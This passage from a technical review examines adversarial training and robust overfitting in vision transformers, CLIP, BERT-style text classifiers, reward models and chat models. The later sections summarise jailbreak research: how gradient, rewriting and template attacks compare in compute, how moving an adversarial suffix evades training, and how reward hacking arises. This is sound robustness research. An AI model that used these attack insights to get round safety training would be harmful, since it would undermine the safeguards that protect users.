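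The score takes little compute, because one backward pass provides the gradients for every layer. But the approximation leaves out the curvature that makes a minimum sharp. If a network fits every attacked example perfectly, all these gradients are zero, even if the loss rises steeply nearby.

The score also depends on the relative scale of a layer's query and key weights. Doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves every attention score unchanged, but it halves the gradient for the queries and doubles it for the keys. A layer may therefore score high because it still has much to learn or has small weights, rather than because it overfits.

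The method first trains the whole network with ordinary adversarial training. It then selects about 5% of the layers, freezes the rest and rescores the layers every ten epochs. For each update, it shifts the selected weights by a small amount ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there on the same adversarial images, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights where the loss stays low after a small shift, and it lengthens an epoch by only about 3%.

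Of the 36 candidate layers in DeiT-Ti, the smallest DeiT, layers 11, 10, 13, 8 and 16 scored highest on CIFAR-10. The same five scored highest on CIFAR-100, and the rankings for ViT-S and Swin-B also hardly changed between the datasets. Gopal and colleagues infer that some layers are structurally prone to overfitting, but stable differences in weight size could produce the same result. The ranking also can't establish that attention overfits more, because the layer numbers don't show which layers are attention and which are feed-forward.

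The networks were trained against 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 0.03, slightly below 8/255. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first four result columns are for AutoAttack.

| Network | Ordinary adversarial training | Attention dropping and masking | Sharpness-aware, all layers | SAFER | SAFER under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 43.6% | 46.0% | 45.1% | 50.1% | 68.5% |
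| DeiT-S | 47.1% | 48.3% | 46.6% | 51.6% | 70.3% |
| ViT-S | 46.4% | 47.3% | 48.1% | 50.1% | 68.9% |
| ViT-B | 49.1% | 50.0% | 51.8% | 53.5% | 72.0% |
| Swin-S | 44.9% | 46.2% | 47.3% | 50.1% | 52.0% |

SAFER also raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, for example from 75.5% to 82.4% in DeiT-Ti. The headline gain in robust accuracy, also for DeiT-Ti, is 20 points under PGD but 6.5 points under AutoAttack.

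Even that comparison may be unfair. The figures for ordinary training of DeiT-Ti, ViT-S and ViT-B probably come from the earlier paper by Mo and colleagues, since they match its figures to two decimal places even though the two papers describe different budgets, numbers of attack steps and training lengths. Sharpness-aware training of all layers is a better baseline. SAFER beat it by 5.0 points on both DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S, 2.0 on ViT-S and 1.7 on ViT-B. On CIFAR-100, SAFER gained 3.7 points on DeiT-Ti and nothing on ViT-S. On Imagenette, it gained between 2 and 3 points on all four networks.

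The gap between the last two columns suggests gradient masking. On the DeiT and ViT networks trained with SAFER, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 18 to 19 points more than PGD did, compared with 4 to 5 points more after ordinary training. Gopal and colleagues argue that the gradients are not masked, because 100 PGD steps did no more damage than 20 and attacks crafted on other networks were weaker than direct ones. But extra steps didn't correct the error that Jain and Dutta found in transformers either. The second argument also fails for ViT-S, whose accuracy was 68.9% under direct PGD but 64.2% under PGD images crafted on DeiT-S, even though an attack with less information about the network should not do more damage.

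DeiT-Ti with SAFER had about 28% accuracy under FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, but 50.1% under the full AutoAttack. This is impossible with the same budget and settings, so either FAB must have had a larger budget or one of the figures is wrong. Rescaling the attention scores during the attack, as Jain and Dutta did, would be a useful further test.

The choice of layers seems to matter. When Gopal and colleagues updated randomly chosen layers instead of the highest-scoring ones, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 45.4% on DeiT-Ti, about the same as with sharpness-aware training of every layer. Training the highest-scoring layers with ordinary updates would show how much of the benefit comes from flattening the minimum and how much from freezing most of the network, which also limits how much it can memorise.

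The most direct evidence on overfitting comes from training DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs. The model lost accuracy as sharpness-aware training of all layers continued, but it kept improving with SAFER. Testing those checkpoints with AutoAttack would show whether robustness kept rising or PGD became less effective.

### Do more parameters make transformers overfit more?

Gopal and colleagues' results give little support to their claim that much of the overfitting in vision transformers comes from large parameter counts. Under ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy rose with model size, from DeiT-Ti to DeiT-S to ViT-B. SAFER's advantage over sharpness-aware training of all layers was also smallest on ViT-B, the largest of the three, where a method that reduces size-related overfitting should help most. Transformers also aren't always larger than convolutional networks, since DeiT-S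 has slightly fewer parameters than ResNet-50.

Wu and colleagues provide better evidence for the claim. CaiT-S36 was less robust than the much smaller CaiT-XXS24, and its accuracy declined during training. LeViT-384 was slightly less robust than LeViT-256. But Swin-Base, which restricts attention to local windows, trained steadily despite its size. All these networks were trained with a single-step method, which can fail because its attack is too weak.

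An experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues suggests that a weak training attack limited the robustness of at least one large transformer. After training on ImageNet with a single-step attack, XCiT-L12 (104 million parameters) had 43.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 45.2% for the smaller XCiT-M12 (46 million). With a two-step attack, XCiT-L12 reached 47.6%, so having too many parameters can't fully explain its poor first result. A full test would train several model sizes against the same multi-step attack and compare how far accuracy falls from each model's best checkpoint to its last.

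### Anchoring a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning the image-and-caption model CLIP creates a different kind of overfitting, in which the model may become robust on the new dataset but lose its ability to classify images from others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny ImageNet and tracked the relative distance between its weights and the original ones. Both ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning steadily increased this distance, and adversarial fine-tuning increased it more.

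Distance alone doesn't prove harm, because a model has to change to become robust. But average clean accuracy over 16 datasets also fell more with adversarial fine-tuning (from 60.0% to 47.0%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (to 54.8%).

Wang and colleagues anchor the model's predictions instead of its weights. They show each adversarial image to both the model in training and a frozen copy of the original CLIP, and penalise differences between the two predictions. A second penalty compares the trained model's predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image:

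$$L = L_{\text{robust}} + \alpha\,\text{KL}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{orig}}) + \beta\,\text{KL}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{clean}})$$

*L*_robust is the usual loss on adversarial images, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The table shows averages over the 16 datasets. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255.

| Training loss | Clean | Robust |
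|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss only | 47.0% | 27.0% |
| With the anchor | 58.3% | 28.4% |
| With the anchor and the clean–attacked penalty | 55.7% | 32.0% |

The anchor restored most of the lost clean accuracy but added only 1.5 points of robustness. The second penalty, which resembles the consistency loss that reduced robust overfitting in convolutional networks, added another 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy. Forgetting what was learned in pre-training therefore seems to explain the loss of clean accuracy better than it explains the lack of robustness.

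Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack than PGD, average robust accuracy was 10.3% with the adversarial loss only and 17.9% with both penalties. Both figures were lower than under PGD, but the penalties still improved the average. On Tiny ImageNet, the fine-tuning dataset, the penalties lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 17.0% to 13.4%. Higher accuracy on other datasets and lower accuracy on Tiny ImageNet would be expected if the penalties reduce overfitting to Tiny ImageNet.

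## Does adversarial training help or hurt generalisation in text classifiers?

Adversarial training can raise a text classifier's accuracy on unaltered text, mainly when the training changes the embeddings by tiny amounts, but the resulting model may be no harder to fool by swapping words. Training against word swaps protects better against them but often lowers accuracy on unaltered text. In image classifiers, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Most of the evidence on text classifiers dates from 2019 to 2022 and concerns BERT and similar models.

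### Why a tiny perturbation can act as a regulariser

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compare two ways of training on perturbed embeddings. Both keep the loss on the unaltered text and add a second term:

$$\text{PGD-AT:}\quad \ell(f(x),y)+\ell(f(x+\delta),y)$$

$$\text{LDS:}\quad \ell(f(x),y)+\ell(f(x),f(x+\delta))$$

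Here *x* stands for the text's embeddings, *y* for its label and δ for a perturbation that PGD finds. PGD-AT penalises a wrong label on the perturbed text, while LDS (local distribution smoothness) penalises any change in the prediction.

A model with a single weight θ shows what the LDS term does. With squared error and a fixed δ, the loss over *n* examples and its solution are

$$\sum_i(\theta x_i-y_i)^2+n\delta^2\theta^2, \qquad \theta=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+n\delta^2}$$

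The extra term is an ordinary penalty on large weights, so a small perturbation regularises the model slightly and a large one makes it underfit. If the average *x*² is 1, a δ of 0.1 shrinks θ by about 1%, while a δ of 1 halves it.

The perturbations in these experiments are very small. Altinisik and colleagues limited the ℓ2 norm to 0.003. The standard BERT uses 768 numbers per token, so even if the whole perturbation went into one token, each number would move by about 0.0001. An embedding normally has to move much further to reach a synonym's embedding. Image classifiers usually train against much stronger attacks, and standard PGD training also leaves out the loss on unaltered images.

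*SMART* (2019) used a similar smoothness penalty to fine-tune language models. It recommended the penalty especially for tasks with little data, where ordinary overfitting is most likely.

### Embedding perturbations or word swaps?

Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned a small BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using either the long reviews in IMDB or the shorter ones in MR. They also tested each model on Yelp reviews, which it had not trained on.

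Besides PGD-AT and LDS, the comparison includes three methods that swap words during training (A2T, a variant of A2T that uses a language model to propose words, and BERT-Attack). Two others add altered texts before training starts. Back-translation translates a review into another language and back, and SSMBA masks some words and uses a language model to fill the gaps. The table shows attack success averaged over four word-substitution attacks, where lower is better.

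| Training | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR | Trained on IMDB: IMDB / Yelp accuracy | Trained on MR: MR / Yelp accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.8% | 62.0% | 93.5% / 91.2% | 85.3% / 87.1% |
| SSMBA | 61.0% | 60.3% | 93.5% / 91.2% | 85.2% / 87.7% |
| Back-translation | 41.6% | 56.5% | 93.4% / 91.5% | 85.0% / 87.8% |
| A2T | 59.5% | 56.1% | 92.6% / 90.0% | 83.6% / 83.6% |
| A2T with language model | 49.2% | 57.2% | 92.7% / 89.2% | 83.9% / 81.8% |
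| BERT-Attack | 52.6% | 56.1% | 92.6% / 90.0% | 84.6% / 80.4% |
| LDS | 71.4% | 61.5% | 93.2% / 92.1% | 86.5% / 81.8% |
| PGD-AT | 66.2% | 60.5% | 93.8% / 92.1% | 86.6% / 88.2% |

PGD-AT is the only method that beats standard training on all four accuracy tests. It gains between 0.3 and 1.3 points, but Altinisik and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs. LDS lost more than 5 points on Yelp after training on MR, so their conclusion that embedding perturbations generalise best applies only to PGD-AT.

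Training on word swaps lowered accuracy in every case, by up to 6.7 points on Yelp. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that some swaps change the meaning of a review while its training label stays the same. Attacks on images can make labels misleading in a similar way.

They also conclude that training on word swaps gives the most robustness, but in their own results back-translation did best on IMDB by 7.6 points and was within half a point of the best methods on MR, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. They attribute its success on IMDB to the longer reviews, which yield more varied translations. Back-translation was also much faster than word swaps, taking 210 minutes to fine-tune on IMDB compared with about 1,500 to 1,600. PGD-AT took 158 minutes and standard training 79.

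Results also differ widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On IMDB, PGD-AT lowered the success rate of the A2T attack from 59.5% to 43.0%, but raised that of another attack, TextFooler, from 80.6% to 94.7%. The pattern was the same on MR. A2T uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings to choose which word to replace, whereas TextFooler removes words and measures how the prediction changes. Training on perturbed embeddings may flatten the gradient without making the prediction less sensitive to replacing important words. This would be a form of gradient masking, though the two attacks also differ in other ways that could explain the results.

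Altinisik and colleagues checked whether PGD-AT's better accuracy came from memorisation by training BERT to label parts of speech and looking for neurons that specialise in one type of word. Across the eight types they list, the words that most activated these neurons belonged to the right type 46% of the time after standard training, 53% after LDS and 66% after PGD-AT. But the counts are small, and PGD-AT did worse on past-tense verbs and adverbs. The test also used a different task, so it is only indirect evidence about whether the models memorised film reviews.

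### Adversarial pre-training

Pre-training uses far more text than fine-tuning and needs no human labels. In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) perturbed embeddings during pre-training. Their method, ALUM, adds the same kind of loss term as LDS and gives it ten times the weight of the ordinary loss. It changes each number in an embedding by at most 0.00001.

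They pre-trained BERT on Wikipedia for a million steps and used ALUM in the second half. Because ALUM makes each step slower, they also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long. In the table, MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and ANLI is a harder version of the same task. SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and its adversarial version adds a misleading sentence to each passage.

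| Pre-training | MNLI, accuracy | SQuAD 1.1, F1 | Adversarial SQuAD, F1 | ANLI, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1 million steps | 84.5% | 88.5 | 54.0 | 47.4% |
| Standard, 1.6 million steps | 85.0% | 89.6 | 56.2 | 47.8% |
| ALUM | 85.8% | 90.8 | 60.4 | 50.1% |

ALUM improved every score even when the ordinary model got the same training time. It also helped RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on about ten times more text. Another 100,000 steps of ordinary pre-training raised the large RoBERTa's MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while the same number of steps with ALUM raised it to 90.9%.

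The gains on the adversarial datasets are weaker evidence of robustness. These are fixed test sets, so nobody searched for inputs that would fool the ALUM models in particular. Better general language understanding could produce the same gains.

Liu and colleagues suggest that perturbing embeddings may keep inputs closer to realistic text than perturbing the input itself. They don't test this, and the size of the perturbation is a simpler explanation. They also found that comparing predictions works better than enforcing labels when labels are noisy, as in pre-training, where several words may fit a gap equally well. Altinisik and colleagues instead blame noisy labels for the poor robustness of LDS. Their explanation is less convincing, because the term that LDS adds doesn't use the labels.

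### Forgetting during adversarial fine-tuning

Perturbing embeddings doesn't always preserve clean accuracy. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained against weighted averages of the embeddings of each word and its permitted substitutes. These averages cover a much larger region than a tiny ball around the word's embedding, because the region includes the substitutes' embeddings.

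The table gives BERT's accuracy on IMDB and on SNLI, a task similar to MNLI. The last two columns show accuracy when an attacker swaps words using a genetic search or PWWS, which targets the most influential words. RIFT is Dong and colleagues' own method.

| Task | Training | Clean | Genetic attack | PWWS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Standard | 93.1% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| IMDB | Adversarial | 74.6% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
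| IMDB | RIFT | 78.3% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| SNLI | Standard | 89.2% | 40.1% | 19.4% |
| SNLI | Adversarial | 79.4% | 75.7% | 72.9% |
| SNLI | RIFT | 80.5% | 77.5% | 74.3% |

Adversarial training nearly doubled accuracy under the genetic attack on both tasks, but it lowered clean accuracy by 18.5 points on IMDB and 9.8 on SNLI. Together with PGD-AT's small gains, this suggests that the size of the region matters more than whether the perturbation is in the text or the embeddings. The larger drop on IMDB fits this, since an attacker has about 6¹⁰⁸ combinations of words to choose from in an average IMDB review but fewer than 2,000 in an SNLI example. However, Dong and colleagues also gave robustness twice as much weight when training on IMDB, which may have contributed to the larger drop.

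They attribute part of the damage to forgetting. As adversarial fine-tuning continued, the model's weights moved steadily further from their pre-trained values, and more so when training put more emphasis on robustness. The model may then lose general knowledge of language that would have helped it with both clean and attacked texts.

RIFT tries to preserve that knowledge by keeping the original model as a reference. For a batch of *N* texts with the same label, it adds the loss

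$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\log\frac{e^{f(\hat s_i,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(\hat s_i,t_j)}}$$

where *ŝ_i* holds the new model's features for the attacked version of text *i*, *t_i* holds the original model's features for the clean version, and *f* measures their similarity. The loss is low when the features of an attacked text match those of its own clean version better than those of other texts. Comparing texts only within a class avoids spreading all the texts apart, which would work against the classifier. When Dong and colleagues ignored the classes, accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB fell from 77.2% to 76.1%.

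Anchoring the weights worked less well. Penalising their distance from the pre-trained values gave 73.9% under the same attack, slightly below plain adversarial training, and randomly restoring some of the pre-trained weights gave 75.4%. Wang and colleagues likewise kept CLIP's predictions, rather than its weights, close to the originals.

Forgetting seems to explain only a small part of the lost clean accuracy, since RIFT recovered at most 3.7 of the 18.5 points on IMDB. That gain is measured from a clean accuracy of 74.6% for plain adversarial training, but Dong and colleagues give 78.1% in another table, which would reduce the gain to 0.2 points. The higher figure is more plausible, because 74.6% is slightly below the same model's accuracy under attack.

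### Is there a best-to-last drop?

Dong and colleagues call overfitting a dominant problem in adversarial fine-tuning, but they rely on Rice and colleagues' image experiments for this claim. Dong and colleagues trained for up to 20 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy, so their results do not show how much robustness later training would remove. Altinisik and colleagues trained for only four epochs, which may be too short for a decline to appear. Neither study establishes whether robust accuracy in text classifiers falls between the best and last checkpoints, as it does in image classifiers.

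Clean accuracy can't answer this question either. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (2022) studied prefix-tuning, which freezes a language model and trains only a few vectors that the model processes before the text. Adversarial training needed fewer epochs to reach a given clean accuracy and generalised better for the same number of epochs. But 20 epochs of adversarial training took as long as 100 epochs of standard training. A useful test of robust overfitting would run the same word-swap attack on both training and test texts after every epoch, and continue training well past the peak in accuracy on the attacked test texts.

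### Perturbing the attention scores

The experiments so far perturb a model's input or its embeddings. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, perturbed the attention scores instead. If *ã* is the list of scores before softmax, training adds the most harmful small change, which they approximate with one gradient step:

$$r=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g=\nabla_{\tilde a}L$$

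The model then trains on the ordinary loss plus the loss with scores *ã* + *r*. A second version builds the perturbation from the differences between words' scores, so that it has a strong effect even when the scores are nearly equal. The table shows results on two sentiment datasets, SST and IMDB, and on a question-answering task from the bAbI set.

| Training | SST, F1 | IMDB, F1 | bAbI task 2, accuracy |
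|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.3 | 88.8 | 45.1% |
| Adversarial word embeddings | 79.6 | 89.7 | 79.5% |
| Random noise on attention scores | 81.9 | 89.8 | 80.6% |
| Adversarial attention scores | 81.7 | 90.0 | 82.3% |
| Adversarial score differences | 82.2 | 90.2 | 85.4% |

On all ten datasets in the study, random noise provided about two thirds or more of the best adversarial version's gain over standard training. The benefit therefore comes mostly from regularisation, and choosing the worst direction adds a little more.

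The direction mattered more for the correlation between attention and gradient-based word importance. On SST, this correlation was 0.65 after standard training, 0.88 with adversarial score differences and 0.53 with random noise.

Kitada and Iyatomi didn't attack the input text, so their results concern generalisation and not robustness to word swaps. They also used recurrent networks with a single attention layer near the output. Changing the attention scores in such a network only changes how it averages features it has already computed. In a transformer, changing the scores in one layer alters the queries, keys and values in every later layer, so the results may not carry over.

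### Reward models and search systems

More recent work applies adversarial training to models that score text, such as the reward models that score a chatbot's answers. Developers train the chatbot to get higher scores, but it may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models and two kinds of search model against several attacks. For word swaps, simple edits such as misspellings, and injected sentences, they add a penalty of the form

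$$w\,\max(0,\;s(x')-s(x))^2$$

where *s*(*x*) is the score of the original text, *s*(*x*′) is the score of the altered one and *w* sets the strength. The table shows attack success rates for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Clean accuracy is how often it prefers the better answer.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Injected sentences | Clean accuracy |
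|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| PGD on embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Injected sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Training on word swaps barely reduced clean accuracy here, unlike in the sentiment classifiers. One reason may be that the penalty applies only when an alteration raises a text's score, so the model can still lower the score of an answer that a swap has made worse. A classifier that must keep the original label can't adjust in this way. Tamber and colleagues also looked for training strengths that kept the loss low on unaltered validation texts, which favours settings that do little harm.

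PGD on embeddings again improved generalisation more than robustness in one of the search models. It raised average search quality from 57.0 to 58.1, the best result of any single method, but gradient-guided swaps still succeeded every time. Success rates are high throughout partly because the attacks could take up to 512 steps, so the number of edits an attack needs is more informative. For language-model swaps against the reward model, combined training raised that number from 49 to 83.

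Robustness to one attack often did not transfer to others. Training a reranker, a type of search model, on injected sentences almost eliminated its weakness to them, but made it slightly easier to fool with gradient-guided swaps. Training on paraphrases, which earlier work on reward models had proposed, gave little protection against any of the attacks.

Tamber and colleagues then used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train chatbots. Another language model compared the answers and picked those from chatbots trained with the combined reward model 46% of the time, against 40% to 43% for the standard one, with the rest ties. A more strongly trained reward model gave a similar advantage, even though its loss on unaltered texts was worse than the standard model's. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary texts can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work for training a chatbot.

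## Are larger language models easier to make robust?

Larger language models tend to need fewer adversarial examples to become robust. But size alone doesn't reliably protect a model, and robustness learned against one attack carries over only to fairly similar attacks. The studies below don't isolate the effect of attention, because larger models also have more layers, longer token vectors and bigger feed-forward networks. The size comparisons stop at 14 billion parameters, so the trends may not continue in larger chatbots.

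### Size without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned models of many sizes as text classifiers and attacked them by adding a short string of tokens to the end of each text. Their main family, Pythia, ranges from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. All the Pythia models were pretrained on the same set of about 300 billion tokens, so the larger ones did not have more data, unlike in Zimmerli and colleagues' survey of vision models, where they tended to.

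The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, a gradient-based attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Results for Qwen2.5, a newer model family, were similarly mixed.

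In one test, Qwen2.5 chat models did become steadily harder to push into answering harmful requests as they grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers had not. Their measure may understate the trend, because it counts only requests that a model refused before the attack. The smallest model refused about 56% of the harmful requests at that stage, and the largest refused 98%.

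Tamber and colleagues found no steady trend in three public reward models, which had apparently not been adversarially trained. The table gives attack success rates.

| Parameters | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Injected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

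The middle-sized model, with 3 billion parameters, was the most robust to all three kinds of edit, while injected sentences worked more often against larger models. The edit figures come from 300 attacked answers per model, so sampling error can't explain gaps of 20 points or more. But there is only one model of each size, and the largest started from Llama 3.1 while the other two started from Llama 3.2. The 3-billion model may therefore be unusually robust for reasons unrelated to its size.

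### Counting the attacker's compute

A larger model takes more compute to attack simply because it takes more compute to run. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the compute needed to attack Qwen2.5 chat models of three sizes with three types of attack. The gradient-based attack uses the model's own gradients to search for text that weakens its refusals. The rewriting attack uses a second language model to rephrase the request, and the template-based attack disguises the request in stock ways. The table gives the average compute per request, in trillions of operations, at which half the attacks had succeeded, and the success rate after ten steps.

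| Parameters | Compute: gradient | Compute: rewriting | Compute: template | Success: gradient | Success: rewriting | Success: template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% | 97% | 94% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the average risk per unit of compute fell 19.7-fold for the gradient-based attack but only 2.6-fold for the template-based one. At 7 billion parameters, the template-based attack was about 18 times as efficient as the gradient-based one. An attacker who wants to save compute would choose templates, so the extra size protects mainly against an attack that was already inefficient.

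Part of the contrast between 19.7 and 2.6 comes from how the researchers count compute. A model with *N* parameters needs roughly

$$2NL$$

operations to process *L* tokens. The gradient-based attack runs the target model many times per step, so a target 14 times as large makes each step far more expensive. A template step needs only one answer from the target, plus a check by a judge model with 8 billion parameters, whose cost doesn't depend on the size of the target. Risk per unit of compute would therefore fall faster for the gradient-based attack even if the larger model resisted both attacks no better than the smaller one. The success rates after ten steps avoid this problem. They fell by 26 points for the gradient-based attack and 5 points for templates, so the larger model did resist the gradient-based attack better, but the difference is less dramatic.

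Attackers can also save computation by searching for adversarial text on a small model and using it against a large one. Ehghaghi and colleagues found adversarial text using the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and it worked 15% of the time on a newer model with 8 billion parameters. The success rate rose quickly at first, then levelled off well below 50%.

Later training can affect robustness more than size does. Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, is available at four stages of its training, which allows a comparison at fixed size. The template-based attack succeeded every time before any chat training, and 50% of the time after the model had learned from example answers. Its success rate then rose to 67% after training on preferences between answers, and to 90% after reinforcement learning.

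Extra safety training on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters lowered the success rate of the rewriting attack from 98% to 75% but raised the success rate of the gradient-based attack from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training covered attacks in natural language, whereas gradient-based attacks often produce text unlike anything in the training. They did not test adaptive attacks, which would probably lower the robustness of all these models.

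Adversarial training can also appear less useful when the attacker searches more. Tamber and colleagues gave a search model strong adversarial training against simple edits. The training cut a limited attack's success rate from 72% to 9%. When the attack searched longer and more widely, the training cut the rate only from nearly 100% to 78%.

### What larger models gain from adversarial training

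Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers in rounds against the gradient-based attack. In each round they attacked 200 training texts using the current model, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts from the pool and the original data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate on held-out texts from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes.

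Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation, because a larger model uses more of it to process each example. A large model that started out more robust kept its advantage during training but didn't increase it.

Larger language models need fewer examples to become robust, but in Schmidt and colleagues' simple model of data, extra capacity can't replace missing examples. Pre-training may explain the difference, because a large language model has already learned a great deal about text before adversarial training, while the learner in the simple model starts with no knowledge.

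Robustness on held-out texts kept improving with more rounds of training, so the text classifiers showed no sign of robust overfitting, the decline that Rice and colleagues found in image classifiers. However, every round added new attacks, which made the models less likely to memorise old ones. Repeated training on a fixed set of attacked texts could still cause a decline.

### Does the robustness carry over to new attacks?

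How well robustness transfers depends on how different the new attack is. In Howe and colleagues' tests, training against the gradient-based attack also protected models of every size against a weaker attack that doesn't use gradients, and larger models had no particular advantage.

Training on a weak attack, however, helped small models more than larger ones. After small models had trained on texts with random tokens added, the gradient-based attack's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple defences are enough to lower a success rate close to 100%, but that large models, which start from a lower rate, need more sophisticated defences, which they can't learn from random tokens.

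Size helped most when the attack text appeared somewhere other than the end, where it had always been during training. When the attacker placed it 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. Robustness did not transfer reliably at any size when the attack came at the beginning. That last test used only one random seed, but it suggests that part of what even the largest models learned was where to expect an attack.

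An attacker may therefore do better by changing the position of the text than by putting more effort into the original attack. The result also means that a large model can be robust on new texts and still be overfitted to the threat model used in training, as some image classifiers are.

### When attackers and defenders both spend more

Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. If *D* is the defender's compute and *A* the attacker's, their trend lines have the form

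$$A = k\,D^s, \qquad s < 1$$

where *k* and *s* are constants for each model. Suppose *s* were 0.5. A defender who spent four times as much on training would then force the attacker to spend only twice as much. In the experiments, *s* was below 1 for every model size, so attackers could keep the same success rate without matching the growth in the defender's spending. The relationship was even worse for the defender when the attack was new to the model.

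Attacking larger models took more compute for the same amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could come to require less compute than attack if this trend continues. That is an extrapolation from spam classifiers with fewer than 12 billion parameters, and part of the increase must arise because larger models take more compute to run.

The comparison leaves out an advantage that defenders have at any model size. They need to run adversarial training only once, while the attacker in these experiments must spend compute on every text. Even an inefficient defence could therefore be worthwhile against an attacker with thousands of targets. The advantage disappears if one successful attack is enough, or if the same adversarial text works on many requests.

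### Can training on short attacks protect against long ones?

Longer adversarial suffixes, meaning text added after a request, tend to be more effective, but they are expensive to produce during training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that the suffixes used in training can be much shorter than those the model will face. If the attacker's suffix has *M*_test tokens and the training suffix has *M*_train, robustness should depend on

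$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

By this rule, if an attacker goes from 30 tokens to 120, doubling the length used in training can offset the increase. The rule describes only how the two lengths should grow together, not the training length that a particular model needs.

The theory concerns in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Each prompt contains *N* examples of a linear relationship and one new input whose value the model must predict. The attacker adds *M* further examples and may move each by a distance of up to ε. The model is a single attention layer without softmax:

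$$f(E) = E + W_V E\,\frac{E^T W_{KQ} E}{N}$$

Here *E* holds the prompt, *W_V* is the value matrix and *W_KQ* combines the query and key maps. Without softmax, the trained layer's behaviour has an exact formula. Fu and colleagues also replace the adversarial loss with a simpler upper bound.

When the inputs are *d* independent numbers with variance 1, their limit on the error under attack becomes

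$$2d\left(1+\frac{\Gamma_{\text{test}}+\varepsilon^2\psi_{\text{test}}}{(\Gamma_{\text{train}}+\varepsilon^2\psi_{\text{train}})^2}\right), \qquad \psi = \frac{d\,M^2}{(N+M)^2}$$

Γ hardly changes with the suffix length *M*, while ψ grows as *M*² when the suffix is much shorter than the prompt. If the attack terms dominate, the fraction is therefore proportional to *M*_test²/*M*_train⁴, which is the fourth power of (√*M*_test)/*M*_train. *M*_train is raised to the higher power because longer training suffixes shrink the model's weights, and the error depends on the square of those weights.

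This limit guarantees very little, however, because it can never fall below 2*d*, while a model that always predicted zero would have an error of only *d*/2. Shrinking the weights pushes the model towards predicting zero. The theory thus describes how the harm from a suffix may scale, but it doesn't show that a robust model remains useful.

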